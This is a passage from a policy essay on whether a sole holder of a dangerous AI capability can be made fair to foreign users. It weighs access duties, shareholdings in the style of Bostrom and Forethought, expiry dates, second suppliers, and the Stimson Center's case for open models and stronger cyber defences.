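But Pettit would also ask who controls the government that enforces the duty. He wants citizens to control it in several ways. Courts, entrenched rights and a requirement to give public reasons limit what officials can do. A free press, protests and lawsuits let people challenge decisions, and elections let them choose the officials who make them.

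A hospital in the holder's country benefits from all of these, but a foreign hospital has no vote on the laws it depends on. So when the holder's own government enforces the access duty, the duty protects the foreign hospital from the company but leaves it dependent on that government's goodwill.

Accepting exclusive control in return for guaranteed access may still be worthwhile. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, and someone who can interfere only with great difficulty or danger has less power over others than someone who can do it easily. Independent courts, a precise treaty, the risk of losing a foreign data centre and a company that resisted would all make it harder to cut off access. According to RUSI, Microsoft promised Europeans that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend service. It would still have to persuade a judge, and its government might be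 able to change the law.

The public-utility reply is therefore strong for domestic customers and much weaker for foreign ones. The reply would be weaker still if the holder were a government department, because the same government would both owe the duty and enforce it.

### What could be added to access

Foreign parties could also get votes in the body that controls the capability. This would address the complaint that they have no say, if the votes can affect decisions. Forethought's draft reserves 10% of the project's shares for all countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, each would get about 0.03% from the equal half. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get about 1% altogether. A country needs more than 1% of the investment to sit on the governing board.

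Even a larger share might give little influence, because the United States would still have a majority of votes. To protect customers, the rules would have to require a larger majority for decisions about access and prices. They might also give states outside the project a separate vote on any change to the access duty.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers ownership and suggests letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop human-level AI. His model works with one company or several, and he doesn't say which is better. The host government would promise not to nationalise a company or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom hopes that wealthy and powerful investors at home and abroad would then have a personal reason to defend everyone's property rights.

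Shares in the profits need not carry much control. Bostrom gives the example of three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone might buy the first class, but only citizens of countries that accepted certain rules on AI could buy the others. If there were a billion shares with one vote, 50 million with 10 votes and 5 million with 1,000, the holders of one-vote shares would receive about 95% of the profits but have only 15% of the votes. A foreign state that bought a fifth of the one-vote shares would get 19% of the profits and 3% of the votes.

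Bostrom argues that his model would still be fairer than an American government monopoly, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people even if every American had an equal stake. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. The American monopoly scores 0.96, and he estimates the present distribution of shares at 0.90 to 0.92, which is lower but still extremely unequal. He accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

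Owning shares in the holder would protect a country against high prices better than against losing access. Suppose a country buys 2% of the holder's services and owns 2% of its profits. If the holder overcharges its customers by $10 billion, the country pays $200 million too much and, ignoring tax, gets $200 million back through its shares. But if the host government bans exports, dividends won't replace the lost services, such as repairing a hospital's software. Bostrom acknowledges that the host might restrict sales abroad, and that rivals such as China might build their own AI even if they owned many shares.

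Cavello also worries that buying a stake in AI companies means giving up on other ways to control them and becoming "passengers on this ride". Cavello was commenting on proposals for American public ownership, but the concern applies to foreign investors too, because a country with 3% of the votes has little influence over what the company does.

An expiry date would deal better with the complaint about the ban on building. The ban could lapse after three years unless legislators or the treaty's members renewed it. The holder would then have to show again that the danger justifies the ban, whereas it could keep a permanent ban just by blocking repeal. Excluded countries should have a real part in the renewal decision, since the holder's government might otherwise renew the ban routinely. The approaching date would also give the holder a reason to treat customers well, because they might soon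 be able to leave. However, a deadlock over renewal could let the ban lapse by accident while the capability was still dangerous.

A permitted second supplier would reduce domination the most, especially if it were under a different government. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of cutting off a particular customer in a given year. If the two decide independently, the chance that the customer loses both is 1%. If one government controls both and orders the cut-offs, that chance stays at 10%.

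But a second supplier would also give thieves another copy to steal. If each supplier has a 2% chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft rises from 2% to about 4%. Accepting that risk for the sake of independence might be reasonable if the model mainly finds software flaws, but it would be a very bad choice if a stolen copy could help start a pandemic. Adding a second supplier also means there is no longer a sole holder, so it partly gives up the exclusive control it was supposed to make acceptable.

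For most states, an expiry date on the monopoly and votes on renewing it seem more useful than shares alone. Together they give these states some say in whether the monopoly continues, without creating another copy of the model in the meantime.

### A fair monopoly may last too long

Making a monopoly fairer could also make it harder to end. Large banks and important hospitals would probably be among the first to receive good service, and they might then stop lobbying for an alternative. That would leave the village clinics and researchers who still had complaints without their most influential allies. The regulator's staff would depend on the arrangement for their jobs, and foreign countries that owned shares would profit from it. Investors who had not yet recovered the cost of their chips would demand compensation if the government let competitors in.

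Some supporters are attracted partly by the prospect of a lasting advantage. One reason Forethought gives for the United States to join its proposed project is that the plan would let the country "entrench its dominance in AI". The project might need American support, but a country that joins to keep its dominance is unlikely to give it up when the danger has passed.

American holding companies, which owned groups of electric utilities, used their wealth, political influence and complicated structures to evade regulators or buy them off, according to Bunk, a website about American history. The Federal Trade Commission investigated them for seven years from 1928, and Congress then passed a law to control them. But according to the same account, the utility model worked despite weak regulation, because the electricity network grew very quickly. Companies earned profits on the equipment they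 installed, so they looked for new customers. A sole holder of dangerous AI with a similar incentive might serve more people but also become too important to break up.

The objection that an access duty would prolong the monopoly by keeping customers content is a better argument for setting an expiry date than for leaving out the duty. Without the duty, more customers would be unhappy, but the monopoly could also keep more of its profits and spend them on defending its position. Customers would suffer in the meantime, and there is little reason to expect their anger to end the monopoly.

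### Spreading the capability and strengthening defences

Some critics oppose having a sole holder at all, even one that treats everyone fairly. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published during the June suspension by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that governments should worry less about who can use powerful models and more about making computer systems hard to attack. It accepts that restricting Mythos for a time may have been right. But it predicts that restrictions will fail before long and will leave a few companies and agencies with too much power in the meantime.

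The Stimson Center cited researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that downloadable models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones, and concluded that an open equivalent of Mythos would exist within a year. The Vals tests reported in December gave this some support, because DeepSeek's downloadable model came fairly close to OpenAI's restricted one, except on the harder network.

Downloadable models would answer several of the excluded parties' complaints. Nobody can switch them off remotely, researchers can examine them, and countries can adapt them to their own needs. RUSI mentions Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia as examples of regional projects. Downloadable models would leave weaker countries less dependent on one supplier, though still not equal to stronger ones, since running a large model takes chips and skilled staff.

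Better defences are useful whoever has the model. The Stimson Center points out that finding a flaw does not fix it, and that the people who repair software already struggle to keep up with reports. It wants more money and faster procedures for repairs, and tools that recognise an attack by its behaviour even when the flaw it exploits is unknown. It also criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of the main American civilian cybersecurity agency. RUSI adds that focusing on the most advanced models may leave too little attention for basic precautions, such as secure logins and protection against fraudulent emails.

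The disagreement is partly about how people use the time that restrictions give them. Suppose a country needs 12 months to repair its most important systems, and a restriction keeps a dangerous model from attackers for nine. If the country starts at once, its systems are exposed for only three months after attackers get the model. If the restriction makes officials feel safe and they start nine months late, the systems are exposed for 12 months, the same as if they had started at once with no restriction. The Stimson Center fears something like the second outcome, because restrictions compete with repairs for money and attention. That may be right, but a government could avoid this outcome by funding repairs while the restriction lasts. An access duty would also help, since the country's defenders could use the model to find flaws before attackers had it.

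The case for spreading the capability also assumes that defenders can make good use of it. A large bank probably can, but a clinic with one technician may take months to install security fixes, and during that time any criminal with the same model can attack it. Wide availability would often give some people independence while others suffered the attacks.

The case against exclusive control is much weaker for biology than for software. Programmers can fix software and send the new version around the world in a day, but nobody can update the human immune system that way. If a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, better ventilation and faster vaccine production would reduce the harm, but they would take years to build and would not protect everyone. A monopoly might be the least bad choice until those defences existed, even though it would leave other countries dependent on the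 holder. Those countries would still be entitled to an independent check that the danger was real, and to a say in how long the monopoly lasted.
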